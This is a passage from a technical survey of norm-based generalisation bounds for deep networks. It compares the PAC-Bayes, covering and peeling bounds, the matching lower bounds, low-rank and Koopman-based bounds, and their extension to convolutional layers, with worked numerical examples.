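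Because σ depends on β, which is known only after training, the proof uses a grid of values for β and a union bound. The grid only needs to cover values of β^L between γ/(2B) and γ√n/(2B). Below that range, every training margin is below γ, so R̂_γ is 1, and above it the bound exceeds 1. About L·n^(1/(2L)) grid values cover the range, which is 17 for ten layers and 50,000 examples. The union bound then adds ln 17, or about 3, to the quantity under the root, while the logarithms from the layer-by-layer grid in the covering proof added up to about 225 in the earlier example.

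Homogeneity simplifies the proof but is not essential. If the noise in each layer is proportional to that layer's spectral norm, the same calculation gives the same bound without rebalancing, but the proof needs a grid for each of the L spectral norms and a sum of L logarithms. This version also covers activations such as tanh, which meets the two conditions of Lemma 2 but is not homogeneous.

### Theorem 1 and the covering bound

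Substituting σ into the divergence gives Theorem 1 of Neyshabur and colleagues. For fixed γ and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network satisfies

error ≤ R̂_γ + O( √( [ (B²/γ²) L² h ln(Lh) ∏‖A_i‖² Σ‖A_i‖_F²/‖A_i‖² + ln(Ln/δ) ] / n ) ).

The paper also divides the last logarithm by γ², which the proof does not justify when γ exceeds 1. The theorem holds for all weights at once but only for a margin γ fixed in advance, so choosing γ after training requires another union bound.

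Theorem 1 measures each weight matrix's distance from zero. Ledent and colleagues quote it with ‖A_i − M_i‖_F in place of ‖A_i‖_F, for reference matrices M_i. Centring the prior at M_i produces the distances from M_i, but these distances change under rebalancing, so this version needs the layer-by-layer noise levels.

Each ratio ‖A_i‖_F/‖A_i‖ is at least 1, so the bound is at least B∏‖A_i‖√(L³h/n)/γ, up to logarithms. For h = 1000, n = 50,000 and B∏‖A_i‖ = γ, this minimum exceeds 1 for networks with four or more layers. The covering bound reached the same threshold at about 37 layers.

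Bartlett and colleagues show that their final bound, which uses the (2,1) norm, is never worse than Neyshabur's up to logarithmic factors. Replacing each (2,1) norm with √h ‖A_i‖_F and the optimal error shares with equal ones can only increase the correction factor, which becomes L√h(Σ‖A_i‖_F²/‖A_i‖²)^(1/2). Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the two bounds match when all units in a layer have weight vectors of the same length.

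Their paper still contains a longer comparison in which neither bound dominates, but it uses the first preprint of the covering bound, which had the sum of absolute entries. For an orthogonal 1000 × 1000 matrix with entries of equal size, that sum is about 31,600, while the PAC-Bayes term √h‖A‖_F is 1,000. So the PAC-Bayes bound was better for dense weights until the (2,1) norm replaced the entrywise sum in the covering bound.

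The constants and logarithms left out of this comparison matter at realistic sample sizes. For ten rank-one layers of width 1,000 with evenly spread entries, spectral norms of 1 and B = γ = 1, both bounds are 1,000/√n without those factors. With the constants from the proofs, the PAC-Bayes bound becomes about 390,000/√n (for β on the grid). The covering bound, with its original constant of 72 and its factor of ln(2h) ln n, becomes about 5.9 million/√n at n = 50,000. Both are vacuous, but the PAC-Bayes bound is about 15 times smaller, although it is supposedly the weaker of the two.

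### What the 2026 framework changes

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, allow the noise to differ between directions in weight space. They start from a sensitivity matrix S for which the output moves by at most ‖Su‖. They then choose the noise covariance σ²R to minimise an upper bound on the divergence, which gives

R = (I + c SᵀS)⁻¹, with c about 65‖w‖²/γ².

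Directions that affect the output strongly therefore receive less noise. The proof bounds the length of the vector Su directly, so it does not need the spectral norm of a random matrix.

With a diagonal S, the resulting theorem has h² where Theorem 1 has h ln(Lh). For ten layers of width 1,000, these terms are 1,000,000 and about 9,200. Both are under a square root, so the new bound is about ten times larger. It is larger because a diagonal S measures the noise in each layer by its Frobenius norm, about hσ, while the spectral norm is only about 2√h σ. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the result is looser for wide networks, but say it has an advantage for deep ones because ln L disappears. Ignoring constants, even a network of width 10 would need more than 2,200 layers to benefit.

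With a low-rank S, the stated bound replaces h ln(Lh) by the number of outputs K, which for ten classes would shrink the quantity under the root by a factor of about 900. The bound may be true, but the argument given does not prove it, because it has two gaps. First, it replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion and drops the remainder, although the noise is not infinitesimal. Second, the K directions that S retains come from the network's derivative at a particular input, while Lemma 1 needs a single noise distribution that is harmless for all inputs. For the linear unit above, which has K = 1, the difference between one input and all inputs is a factor of √h.

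The framework also has versions for residual and convolutional networks. For a plain ReLU network, its proved version does not improve on Theorem 1 at realistic sizes.

### Three sets of weights

To compare the peeling, covering and PAC-Bayes bounds, set L = 10, h = 1000 and B = γ = 1, and let every spectral norm be 1. Each bound is then a number divided by √n. Ignoring logarithms, and constants except in the peeling bound, the numerators are:

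- Peeling: (√(2 ln 2 · 10) + 1) · ‖A‖_F¹⁰ = 4.7 ‖A‖_F¹⁰
- Covering: 10^(3/2) · ‖Aᵀ‖₂,₁ = 31.6 ‖Aᵀ‖₂,₁
- PAC-Bayes: 10 · √1000 · √(10‖A‖_F²) = 1,000 ‖A‖_F

The three matrices from the table of norms at the start, each used in all ten layers, give:

| Weights | ‖A‖_F | ‖Aᵀ‖₂,₁ | Golowich and colleagues (peeling) | Bartlett and colleagues (covering) | Neyshabur and colleagues (PAC-Bayes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
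| Orthogonal | 31.6 | 1,000 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Rank one, evenly spread | 1 | 31.6 | 4.7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rank one, one nonzero row | 1 | 1 | 4.7 | 32 | 1,000 |

The parameter-counting rate √(L²h²/n) has a numerator of 10,000 in all three cases.

For orthogonal weights, the product of Frobenius norms makes the peeling bound useless, and the other two bounds are three times worse than counting parameters. Strictly, the peeling bound requires a scalar output, so the last matrix would be a single row with Frobenius norm 1. This lowers 4.7 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁴, which does not affect the comparison.

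For rank-one weights, the order of the bounds reverses because the Frobenius and spectral norms are equal and the peeling bound depends least on depth. Moving all the weight into one row improves only the covering bound.

For matrices between these extremes, the peeling bound grows quickly with rank. If each layer has rank r, with all nonzero singular values equal to 1 and rows of equal length, the peeling numerator is 4.7r⁵ and the covering and PAC-Bayes numerators are 1,000√r. The peeling numerator is smaller at rank three (about 1,150 against 1,730) but larger at rank four (about 4,800 against 2,000). The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds remain below the parameter-counting rate up to rank 100, while the peeling bound does so only up to rank four.

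Depth affects the comparison as much as rank does. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists the same bounds for two-layer ReLU networks, where peeling multiplies only two Frobenius norms. For an orthogonal hidden layer of width 1,000 and a single output whose weight vector has length 1, the numerators are about 84 for peeling, 1,000 for covering and 2,000 for PAC-Bayes. With a second orthogonal hidden layer, peeling and covering are nearly equal, at about 3,000 and 2,800. With a third, the peeling numerator is 20 times the covering numerator. For shallow networks with a scalar output, the peeling bound can therefore be the best of the three even when the weights have full rank.

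The 2018 paper also proves a bound for two-layer networks by adding up the complexity of the hidden units instead of the layers. For a fixed number of outputs, the bound's numerator is of order ‖A_1 − M_1‖_F‖A_2‖_F + ‖M_1‖‖A_2‖_F + √h, where M_1 contains the initial hidden weights. Unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, it does not multiply the Frobenius distance from initialisation by √h. The separate √h term comes from a union bound over the units' norms and may be an artefact of the proof.

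### The assumptions side by side

| | Bartlett and colleagues | Neyshabur and colleagues | Golowich and colleagues, Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms multiplied across layers | Spectral | Spectral | Frobenius |
| Norms added across layers | (2,1) | Frobenius | None |
| Explicit size factors | ln h | L√(h ln(Lh)) | About √L |
| Activations | Fixed, Lipschitz, σ(0) = 0 | ReLU | Element-wise, 1-Lipschitz, positively homogeneous |
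| Output | One score per class | One score per class | One real number |
| Reference matrices | Any, chosen in advance | Zero | Zero |
| Chosen after training without a further union bound | Norms and margin | Norms | Neither |
| Proof | Covering numbers, then Rademacher complexity | Gaussian noise and PAC-Bayes | Peeling inside an exponential |

A common misquotation of these results replaces the Frobenius norms in the peeling theorem with spectral norms. For ten orthogonal layers, that changes the numerator from 4.7 × 10¹⁵ to 4.7. The paper does use spectral norms in other results, such as its depth-independent corollaries, but not in its main theorem.

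The other misquotation attributes to one of the three papers a bound of B∏‖A_i‖/(γ√n) with no further factor, which none of them proves. The missing factor is at least L^(3/2) in the covering bound and L^(3/2)√h in the PAC-Bayes bound. The misquotation may come from the covering paper's lower bound, where the product appears without a further factor.

Golowich and colleagues give an upper bound whose only norm is the spectral norm. It follows from covering all Lipschitz functions of the input, and it shrinks as n^(−1/d), where d is the input dimension, instead of n^(−1/2). For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, so increasing the number of training examples from 1 to 50,000 reduces the bound by less than half a per cent.

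## Lower bounds, and quantities that replace the product of norms

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a bound in terms of spectral norms has to include their product, so B∏‖A_i‖/(γ√n) alone would be the best possible bound of this kind if it were valid. Golowich and colleagues then proved that the product has to be multiplied by a factor of √h if only the spectral norms are controlled. Both results are lower bounds on the complexity of a class of networks, and each relies on particular networks or inputs. A new upper bound can be smaller if it makes an extra assumption that excludes those networks or inputs.

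### Why the product must appear

ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most 2r include every linear predictor x ↦ a·x with ‖a‖ ≤ r, because t = σ(t) − σ(−t). To compute a·x, a network can use a first matrix whose only nonzero rows are a and −a, middle layers that pass the two results on, and a last layer that subtracts the second from the first. The first matrix has spectral norm at most √2·r, the last has √2 and the others have 1, so the product is at most 2r.

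The complexity of these linear predictors is (r/n) E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖, which is at least r‖X‖_F/(√2 n) by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality. Replacing r by r/2, we get a complexity of at least 0.35 r‖X‖_F/n for the networks whose product of norms is at most r. This is 0.35 rB/√n when the inputs have length B.

Theorem 3.4 in the paper states the lower bound as c·r‖X‖_F for a constant c, without dividing by n. The paper's definition of Rademacher complexity includes the factor 1/n, but the last lines of the proof drop it. The stated bound cannot be right. If every input has norm B, the bound equals c·rB√n, which grows with n, but no output exceeds rB, so the complexity cannot exceed rB either.

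This lower bound holds for every set of inputs, but it applies to the scores before any loss. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, explain why it may not carry over to a bounded loss. They use the fat-shattering dimension at scale t, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way with margin t around a common threshold. Learning to accuracy t under every distribution requires at least about that many examples. For linear predictors of norm r on d-dimensional inputs, the fat-shattering dimension is of order min{d, (rB/t)²}. With rB/t = 1,000 and d = 10, that is about 10, whereas making the Rademacher complexity smaller than t requires about a million examples. A proof might avoid the product of norms by working with the bounded loss directly instead of first removing the loss by contraction, which makes the product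 unavoidable.

### Why spectral norms are not enough

Theorem 7 of Golowich and colleagues concerns networks whose matrices have Schatten p-norms of at most M_1, …, M_L. For some inputs of length B and some loss with Lipschitz constant 1/γ, the complexity is at least a constant times

B · M_1 ⋯ M_L · h^max(0, 1/2 − 1/p) / (γ√n).

The width h does not appear when p is at most 2. For the spectral norm (p = ∞), the extra factor is √h, which is about 32 at width 1,000.

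The proof places n/h inputs along each of h coordinate axes. The first matrix is diagonal, the activation returns the largest coordinate, and the later layers only multiply the result by a constant. An input on axis k then has an output proportional to max(0, w_k), where w_k is the k-th diagonal entry, so we can choose each w_k separately. We make w_k positive if the random signs on axis k have a positive sum and negative otherwise. Each axis then contributes about √(n/h) to the correlation with the random signs, for a total of about √(hn). Under a spectral-norm limit, every diagonal entry can be as large as the limit itself, but under a Schatten p-norm limit, h entries of equal size can each be only h^(−1/p) times the limit.

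With one input per axis, n = h = 1,000 and a spectral norm of 1, the complexity is B/2. The product of spectral norms divided by √n would give 0.03B.

The activation in this construction takes a maximum over the whole layer, so it is not element-wise. The theorem therefore left open whether ordinary ReLU networks with a single output also need the factor √h. The theorem bounds Rademacher complexity, and as in the linear example, such a bound does not determine how many examples are needed to learn with a bounded loss.

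For p = 2, the lower bound matches the peeling bound except for the factor of √L. A guarantee that uses only Frobenius norms must therefore depend on their product.

### What one hidden layer needs

Vardi and colleagues answer both questions for networks x ↦ A_2 σ(A_1 x) with a single output. Their Theorem 1 applies to activations with a kink at zero, such as the ReLU. If the input dimension is large enough, the networks with given limits on ‖A_1‖ and ‖A_2‖ can shatter about

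h · (B‖A_1‖‖A_2‖/t)²

points with margin t. The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the width.

The width matters because the activation can undo cancellations. An h × h matrix with random entries ±1/√h has a spectral norm that stays bounded as h grows, because the signs largely cancel. Taking absolute values, which two ReLUs can do, makes every entry 1/√h and raises the spectral norm to √h. If the activation were the identity, the same class would contain only linear predictors and the width would not matter.

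The theorem also indicates how little norm a network needs to memorise. In high dimension, a network can fit any labelling of n points with margin t once B‖A_1‖‖A_2‖/t is of order √(n/h), which is about 7 for n = 50,000 points and width h = 1,000.

Limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer is sufficient. For any 1-Lipschitz element-wise activation with σ(0) = 0, Theorem 2 of the same paper bounds the required sample size by (B‖A_1‖_F‖A_2‖/t)², up to logarithms. Since ‖A_1‖_F² can be as large as h‖A_1‖², the upper and lower bounds agree in the worst case. Vardi and colleagues connect ‖A_1‖_F‖A_2‖ to training through the sum ‖A_1‖_F² + ‖A_2‖². Rescaling the two layers of a ReLU network without changing its function reduces this sum to 2‖A_1‖_F‖A_2‖ at best, and gradient methods on the logistic loss tend towards networks where the sum is small.

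In these results, the input dimension can be as large as the construction requires. For a fixed dimension d, the paper's lower bound is only of order min{hd, √d · B‖A_1‖_F‖A_2‖/t}, and it holds only when that quantity exceeds a multiple of d. For CIFAR-10 images, with B‖A_1‖_F‖A_2‖/t = 1,000 and a wide layer, the lower bound is about 55,000 examples and the upper bound is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nobody had closed this gap when the paper appeared.

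### Smooth activations and shared weights

Spectral norms can be enough to control the complexity when the activation σ has no kink. Suppose σ(z) = Σ a_j z^j for all |z| ≤ B‖A_1‖, and let σ̃(z) = Σ |a_j| z^j. Theorem 4 of Vardi and colleagues then bounds the complexity by ‖A_2‖ σ̃(B‖A_1‖)/√n, which does not contain the width.

One way to derive this is to start with a single power, σ(z) = z^j. If w_k are the rows of A_1 and v_k the entries of A_2, the network computes Σ v_k (w_k·x)^j. This is a linear predictor applied to the list of all products of j coordinates of x, and the list has length ‖x‖^j, which is at most B^j. The squared length of the weight vector is

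Σ_k Σ_l v_k v_l (w_k·w_l)^j ≤ ‖A_2‖² ‖A_1‖^(2j),

by Schur's inequality for entrywise products of matrices. The bound for linear predictors gives ‖A_2‖(B‖A_1‖)^j/√n, and adding up the powers proves the theorem.

The theorem thus escapes the factor √h by assuming that the activation has a rapidly converging power series. This assumption becomes expensive as the activation approaches the ReLU. The paper considers a smoothed ReLU with a sharpness parameter r, which differs from the ReLU by at most 1/(2r√π). For B‖A_1‖ = 1, the values are:

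| Sharpness r | Largest difference from the ReLU | σ̃(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 87 million |

At width 1,000, the Frobenius bound for general activations exceeds its spectral counterpart by at most √1000, or 32. The smooth bound is therefore useful only for fairly blunt activations or extremely wide layers. (The closed-form estimate in the paper is looser still and gives about 13,700 at r = 3.)

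For deeper networks, the result extends only to activations that are pure powers. With three hidden layers and σ(z) = z², the bound contains the spectral norm to the power 14 and B to the power 8. These powers are unavoidable because outputs of that size occur.

Sharing weights also avoids the width factor, because a convolutional layer cannot have independent random rows. If the activation is 1-Lipschitz and each input coordinate belongs to at most m patches, a convolutional hidden layer followed by a linear output layer needs about 2m(B‖A_1‖‖A_2‖/t)² examples, regardless of the number of patches.

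### Measuring from the initial weights

For general Lipschitz activations, Magen and Shamir show that bounding the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others gives a guarantee independent of width and depth. Let K be the product of the later spectral norms and let B = 1. Dropping all singular values of A_1 below t/K changes the output by at most t and leaves at most q² singular values, where q = K‖A_1‖_F/t. The network is then close to a Lipschitz function of at most q² variables, and the proof uses a cover of all such functions. The required sample size is of order q^(cq²), which is 10¹⁰⁰ for q = 10 and c = 1.

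This argument fails if the Frobenius limit applies to the distance from a nonzero reference matrix, because the reference matrix can have many singular values above the threshold. Their counterexample uses m inputs and a layer of width 2m. The reference matrix maps each input to a code for its index i. For each of the 2^m possible labellings, a change of Frobenius norm at most 1 adds a code for the entire labelling to every output. This is possible because the unit ball in m dimensions can hold 2^m well-separated codes. A fixed Lipschitz function then computes the i-th label from the two codes, so the class shatters all m inputs with a constant margin, for any m.

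However, a class without a useful uniform guarantee can still be learnable. Magen and Shamir build a similar example in which the Lipschitz function is convex, so it can serve as the loss of a linear model. If the inputs have length at most 1, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights one example at a time, has an expected excess risk of at most DK/√n, where D is the largest allowed distance from the reference matrix and K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. For D = K = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.01. The lower bounds in this area limit guarantees that hold for every function in a class, so an analysis of one algorithm can avoid them. This analysis requires a convex problem, and training a deep network is not convex.

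For one hidden layer with an element-wise activation, the size-independent bound of Magen and Shamir in terms of ‖A_1 − M_1‖_F, where M_1 contains the initial hidden weights, requires a smooth activation. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, remove this assumption at the cost of a logarithm of the width. They also replace the Frobenius distance with a path norm. For a single output with weights v_k, hidden weights w_k and initial hidden weights w_k⁰, it is

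κ = Σ |v_k| ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖.

Their proof writes the trained network as two parts. The first applies the trained output weights to the initial hidden units. These units are fixed features, so this part is a linear predictor and contributes

(‖A_2‖/n) · √( Σ_k Σ_i σ(w_k⁰·x_i)² ).

The second part contains the changes σ(w_k·x) − σ(w_k⁰·x). Dividing each change by the distance ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖ leaves a function of bounded size, and the distances move into κ. This normalisation takes over the role that homogeneity plays in the peeling proofs. It becomes unstable for very small distances, so the proof treats those separately and groups the others into ranges that double in size. The second part contributes at most

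κ · (4.24 ‖X‖_F + c‖X‖)/n,

where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the data matrix and c grows like √(ln h).

The path norm κ is never larger than the product ‖A_2‖‖A_1 − M_1‖_F. When all output weights equal 1/√h, κ is smaller than the product by a factor of √h if training moves only one hidden unit, and equal to it if training moves every unit by the same distance. In the second case, the corresponding term in the covering bound is still √h times larger than κ.

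Lei and Xie state that the first part, without the factor ‖A_2‖, does not increase with the width h under Kaiming initialisation, a standard random scheme. This holds if the initial entries have variance of order 1/h. In the common version, with variance 2/d for d inputs, the sum over units grows in proportion to h/d. At d = 1,024 and their largest width of 262,144, the square root of the sum is 16 times the input length.

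For ReLU networks with limits on ‖A_2‖ and on the Frobenius distance D from initialisation, they also prove a lower bound of

‖A_2‖(D − r_0)‖X‖_F/(5.7n) + ‖A_2‖ √( Σ_k Σ_i σ(w_k⁰·x_i)² )/(2.8n),

where r_0 is the length of the shortest initial weight vector and D must be at least r_0. The abstract describes the lower bound as tight up to a constant factor, while the main text has a logarithmic factor. Both can be correct when D is well above r_0. If the inputs spread over many more than ln h directions, ‖X‖ is much smaller than ‖X‖_F and the logarithm does not matter. If they lie close to a single line, it does. With the 2/d version of Kaiming initialisation, r_0 is close to √2 in high dimension, so the lower bound does not apply to networks that move less than that in total.

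The path-norm bound is consistent with the counterexample for nonzero reference matrices. The counterexample needs a function that acts on the whole hidden layer jointly, but the path-norm bound is for networks where the activation acts on each unit separately and the output only adds up the results.

### Replacing worst-case factors by observed ones

The covering proof uses products of spectral norms as worst-case bounds on the length of each layer's input and on the growth of errors after that layer. On actual data, the input lengths and error growth can be far smaller. In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues posed the open problem of replacing worst-case Lipschitz constants with empirical averages. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, proved a bound that uses the lengths of the hidden activations and the norms of the Jacobians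 between layers (the matrices of derivatives of one layer's output with respect to another's), measured on the training data.

The difficulty is that "all networks with short activations on the training set" is a class that depends on the sample. The solution is to change the loss and leave the class alone. For each layer, choose a limit b_i and add a penalty that rises from 0 to 1 as the length of the layer's output rises from b_i to 2b_i. The augmented loss is the maximum of the original loss and these penalties, and it has three useful properties:

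- It is never smaller than the original loss, so a bound on its expectation also bounds the original risk.
- It equals the original loss on every training example that respects the limits, so the empirical risk does not increase.
- It equals 1 once a layer's output is longer than 2b_i, so the proof never has to follow errors through longer activations.

A union bound over a grid of limits then allows the limits to be chosen after training. Penalising large Jacobians works the same way but needs a smooth activation, because the derivative of a ReLU network jumps when a unit switches on or off.

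Ledent and colleagues use the augmented loss for activations only. Their bound replaces the factor B∏‖A_j‖ for layer i with the product of the spectral norms from layer i onwards, multiplied by the larger of 1 and the maximum observed length of that layer's inputs. Consider ten layers of spectral norm 2, with B = 1 and activations of length 1. The factor falls from 1,024 to 2 for the tenth layer and to 64 for the fifth, but it stays at 1,024 for the first. Reducing the first layer's factor requires using the Jacobians as well.

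Bounds of this kind avoid the lower bound in terms of the product of spectral norms by assuming that the network behaves better on the training data than its norms guarantee. The linear predictors in the proof of that lower bound do not satisfy this assumption. Their Jacobian has norm ‖a‖ at every input, which is half the product of the spectral norms, so replacing the product with the measured Jacobian norm would improve the bound by only a factor of 2.

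### Splitting a matrix at a singular value

The rank bounds of Ledent and colleagues combine parameter counting with norms inside each layer. If the singular values s_k of an h × h matrix A satisfy Σ s_k^p ≤ M^p for some p between 0 and 2, a threshold τ splits A into a low-rank part, with the singular values above τ, and a tail with the rest.

Each singular value above τ contributes at least τ^p to the sum, so there are at most (M/τ)^p of them. A matrix of that rank has about 2h(M/τ)^p free parameters, which is also the logarithm of the covering number for such matrices, up to logarithmic factors. The tail consists of the remaining singular values, at most h of them and each at most τ, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most hτ². Approximating every coordinate of the tail's output within η, for inputs of norm B, requires a cover whose size has logarithm about hτ²B²/η². This cover measures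 distance by the largest error in any coordinate, which avoids the extra factor of the width that a Frobenius-norm constraint caused in the covering proof of Bartlett and colleagues.

A higher threshold makes the first part cheaper and the tail more expensive. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when τ^(p+2) = M^p (η/B)², and the result is

ln N(η) ≈ 2h · (MB/η)^(2p/(p+2)).

As p goes to 0, M^p tends to the rank and the right-hand side tends to 2h times the rank, which is a parameter count. As p grows, the norm and the required precision matter more.

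To see the trade-off, take the 1000 × 1000 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.01, and let B = 1. Without logarithms, the formula gives:

| p | Error η = 0.1 | Error η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1 | 46,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0 | 2 million | 2 million |

The best p depends on the precision, and the theorem holds for all p at once, so one can choose p after training. For this matrix, a direct split would be far better. Counting the top singular value as 2,000 parameters and measuring the actual tail, with squared Frobenius norm 0.1, gives a total of about 2,010 at η = 0.1 and 102,000 at η = 0.001. The Schatten bound is larger because it must hold for the worst matrix with the same value of Σ s_k^p. With a union bound over the rank and the tail norm, one should be able to choose the direct split after training too.

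For a whole network, the proof combines the layers as in the covering argument. Let all layers have width h, use 1-Lipschitz activations and the same p in every layer, and write P = B∏‖A_i‖. For layer i, let r_i be the sum of (s_k/‖A_i‖)^p over its singular values. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant K, Theorem 3.2 of Ledent and colleagues bounds the gap, up to logarithms, by

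√(L³/n) + (LK)^(p/(p+2)) · √(L/n) · √( Σ P^(2p/(p+2)) · r_i^(2/(p+2)) · (2h)^(1+p/(p+2)) ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The extra power of h comes from converting coordinate-wise errors into Euclidean lengths between layers. At p = 2, the bound still depends on the layer's dimensions, even in a single-layer network, because it counts the parameters of the low-rank part. It therefore does not reduce to the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues.

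The product of spectral norms is now raised to the power p/(p+2). A product of 1,024 contributes a factor of 32 at p = 2, 10 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 0, where the product appears only in logarithms. This does not violate the lower bound on the product, because the theorem assumes a bounded loss and its bound can depend on the width. For the same reason, the linear predictors in ten dimensions did not violate the lower bound.

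At p = 0, the required sample size is of order L²hr for matrices of rank r, compared with L²h² for parameter counting. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, these are one million and 100 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 4.5 before constants and logarithms, so it is still vacuous.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, is a reason to expect small values of p to suit deep networks. For a linear network with product A = A_L ⋯ A_1 and wide enough layers, the smallest possible value of Σ‖A_i‖_F² is L · Σ s_k^(2/L), where s_k are the singular values of A. With ten layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds 40% as much to this minimum as a singular value of 1, so weight decay favours removing small singular values. With nonlinear activations, the corresponding results hold only under specific conditions.

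Ledent and colleagues usually use zero as the reference matrix, because r_i then reflects the rank of the trained matrix. If training adds a low-rank change to a full-rank starting matrix, the starting matrix is the better reference.

### Gaussian complexity and Koopman operators

Another approach to low rank bounds the Gaussian complexity of one layer at a time. According to Ledent and colleagues, the resulting bound for networks of rank r is of order

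C^L · B∏‖A_i‖ · L r √(h/n),

with a constant C of at least 11. Its proof is short and it has fewer logarithms, but for ten layers C^L is at least 26 billion. It keeps both the full product and √h, so it does not escape either lower bound. The rank takes the place of the (2,1) or Frobenius norms. An assumption of low rank does weaken the case for the width factor, since a diagonal matrix of rank r can use only r axes in the construction of Golowich and colleagues, which then gives √r instead of √h.

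Koopman operators lead to a bound that favours full rank. The Koopman operator of a map T sends a function g to the composition g(T(x)), so a network is the result of applying one operator per layer to a final function g. Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-based generalization bound*, measure these functions with a Sobolev norm, which limits a function's size together with its derivatives up to some order s. When s exceeds half the dimension, functions of norm at most R have complexity at most a constant times R/√n, as linear predictors do. It remains to bound how much each layer can increase the norm. For an invertible matrix A, a change of variables in the Fourier transform gives

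‖g∘A‖ ≤ ( max(1, ‖A‖^s) / √|det A| ) · ‖g‖.

For an orthogonal matrix this factor is 1, so the bound avoids the factor √h and the large (2,1) norm that orthogonal layers have in the covering bound. But the bound is extremely sensitive to small singular values. If all singular values of a 1000 × 1000 matrix are 0.99, the factor is about 150. For a matrix of the same size with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/1000, it exceeds 10²⁵⁰.

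This bound escapes the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues because it assumes smoothness as well as invertible weights. Invertibility alone would not be enough, since the diagonal entries in their construction can all be ±1 in the spectral case, which makes their matrices orthogonal and therefore invertible. The final function must have a finite Sobolev norm of order above h/2, which the maximum in their construction lacks. The activations must also preserve such norms. The ReLU does not, because it makes the composed function constant along whole directions, so the theory needs smooth, invertible activations. The final function's Sobolev norm can grow quickly with the width, so the bound is independent of width only if that norm stays bounded.

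## Shared weights: convolutional, recurrent and graph networks

Convolutional, recurrent and graph networks reuse the same few parameters at every position of an image, every step of a sequence or every node of a graph. The earlier theorems still hold for the full matrices of such a network, but the resulting bound is far too large because the norms of these matrices include every copy of a parameter. Using the norm of the small shared kernel instead can give a false bound.

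### A convolution as a matrix

A convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 kernel computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the nine input pixels around it. On a 32 × 32 image with one channel and wrap-around edges, this is multiplication by a 1024 × 1024 matrix. Each row contains the same nine weights at different positions, and zeros elsewhere.

The theorems require the operator norm of the convolution, which is the spectral norm of its full matrix. This can be larger than the norm of the kernel. For example, the 3 × 3 averaging kernel, whose nine weights all equal 1/9, has norm 1/3 when reshaped into either a vector or a 3 × 3 matrix. The full matrix maps a constant image to itself, so its spectral norm is 1. Using the kernel norm instead makes the product over ten such layers too small by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

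The operator norm of a k × k convolution lies between the norm of the reshaped kernel and k times that norm. The upper bound holds because each pixel belongs to at most k² patches, and the averaging kernel attains this bound. When the patches do not overlap, the operator norm equals the norm of the reshaped kernel.

The operator norm is easy to compute when the edges wrap around, because the singular values are then the magnitudes of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform, as *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) shows. Most networks pad the image with zeros instead, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the Fourier formula then no longer holds. The formula still gives an upper bound when applied to a slightly larger image, because a zero-padded 3 × 3 convolution on 32 × 32 pixels is part of a wrap-around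 convolution on 33 × 33. For the averaging kernel, zero padding lowers the norm from 1 to 0.994.

The other norms grow with the number of copies. The layer has only nine parameters, but each of the 1,024 rows of its weight matrix has length 1/3, so the Frobenius norm is 32/3, or about 10.7, and the (2,1) norm is about 341.

### Pooling

*Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) assumes that every pooling layer is 1-Lipschitz, which rules out max-pooling over overlapping windows. If 3 × 3 windows move two pixels at a time, one pixel can fall into four of them, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 2. Three such layers multiply the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants by 8. Average pooling over separate 2 × 2 windows is a linear map of norm 1/2, so it halves the product.

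The Lipschitz constant of max-pooling also depends on the choice of norm. Max-pooling is 1-Lipschitz when distance is measured by the largest change in any single pixel, even if the windows overlap, and covering proofs can use this.

### Counting parameters, with norms inside a logarithm

Long and Sedghi avoid the copies by covering the set of kernels instead of the layers' outputs. Let W be the number of trainable weights, counting each kernel once, and let β be the sum over layers of the operator-norm distance between the trained and the initial convolution. The initial convolutions have operator norm 1, the inputs have length at most 1, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant λ ≥ 1. For β of at least 5, fixed in advance, their Theorem 2.1 bounds the gap by

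C √( (W(β + ln λ) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

for an unspecified constant C.

The proof changes one kernel at a time. If layer i has moved by β_i, its operator norm is at most 1 + β_i, so a change at one layer reaches the output multiplied by at most ∏(1 + β_i) ≤ e^β. The map from kernels to losses is therefore Lipschitz with a constant of order λe^β. A ball in W dimensions can be covered by about (1/η)^W balls of radius η, and the bound uses the logarithm of this count, so the Lipschitz constant also enters only through its logarithm. As a result, the product of norms that multiplied the earlier bounds contributes only the β in this formula, which does not depend on the number of pixels.

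The drawback is the factor √W. Ten layers with 64 channels and 3 × 3 kernels have W = 368,640 weights. If each layer moves by 1, then β = 10, and for n = 50,000 the bound is about 8.6, ignoring constants. The theorem also has a version that shrinks as 1/n when the training loss is close to zero, but this helps only once Wβ is below n.

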